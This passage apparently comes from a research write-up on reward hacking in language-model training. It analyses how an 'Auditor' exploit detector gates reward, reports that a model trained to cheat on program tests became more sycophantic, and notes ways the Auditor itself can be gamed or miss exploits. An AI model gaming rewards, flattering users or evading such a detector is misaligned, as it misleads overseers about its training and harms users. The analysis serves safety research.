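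The contest also produced evidence that learning to exploit one score can make a model more likely to exploit another. A Hacker that had learned only to cheat on program tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. An AND of two criteria is weaker if exploitation spreads between them in this way.

When a gate multiplies a raw score, the result depends on where the score's zero lies. With g = 1, an honest answer with R = −1 and A = 0.95 gets a gated reward of −0.95, while an exploit with R = 5 and A = 0.05 gets a higher reward, 0.25. When R is negative, lowering A even raises the reward by moving it toward zero. The gate therefore needs scores with a low enough zero point.

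Adding log A to the log-sigmoid sum would avoid this, because it treats "not an exploit" as one more criterion. Suppose an honest output has p = 0.81 and A = 0.95, while an exploit gets a perfect score from the reward models but only 0.05 from the Auditor. At γ = 1, training would multiply the exploit's odds relative to the honest output by 0.05/(0.81·0.95), or 0.065. The ceiling alone would allow a factor of up to 1.23. At γ = 0.1, the factor with log A would be about 10^(−12), so weakening the KL penalty would make the exploit relatively less likely. Beigi and colleagues did not test this version, and the calculation depends on the Auditor being right.

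The Auditor is a learned score that training can exploit. Beigi and colleagues argue that training it against the Hacker makes it robust to the weaker optimization pressure of ordinary training, but gaming was still almost five times as common as in the starting model. The Auditor also receives only the reward model's activations as input, so it would probably miss an exploit whose activations look like those of a good answer.
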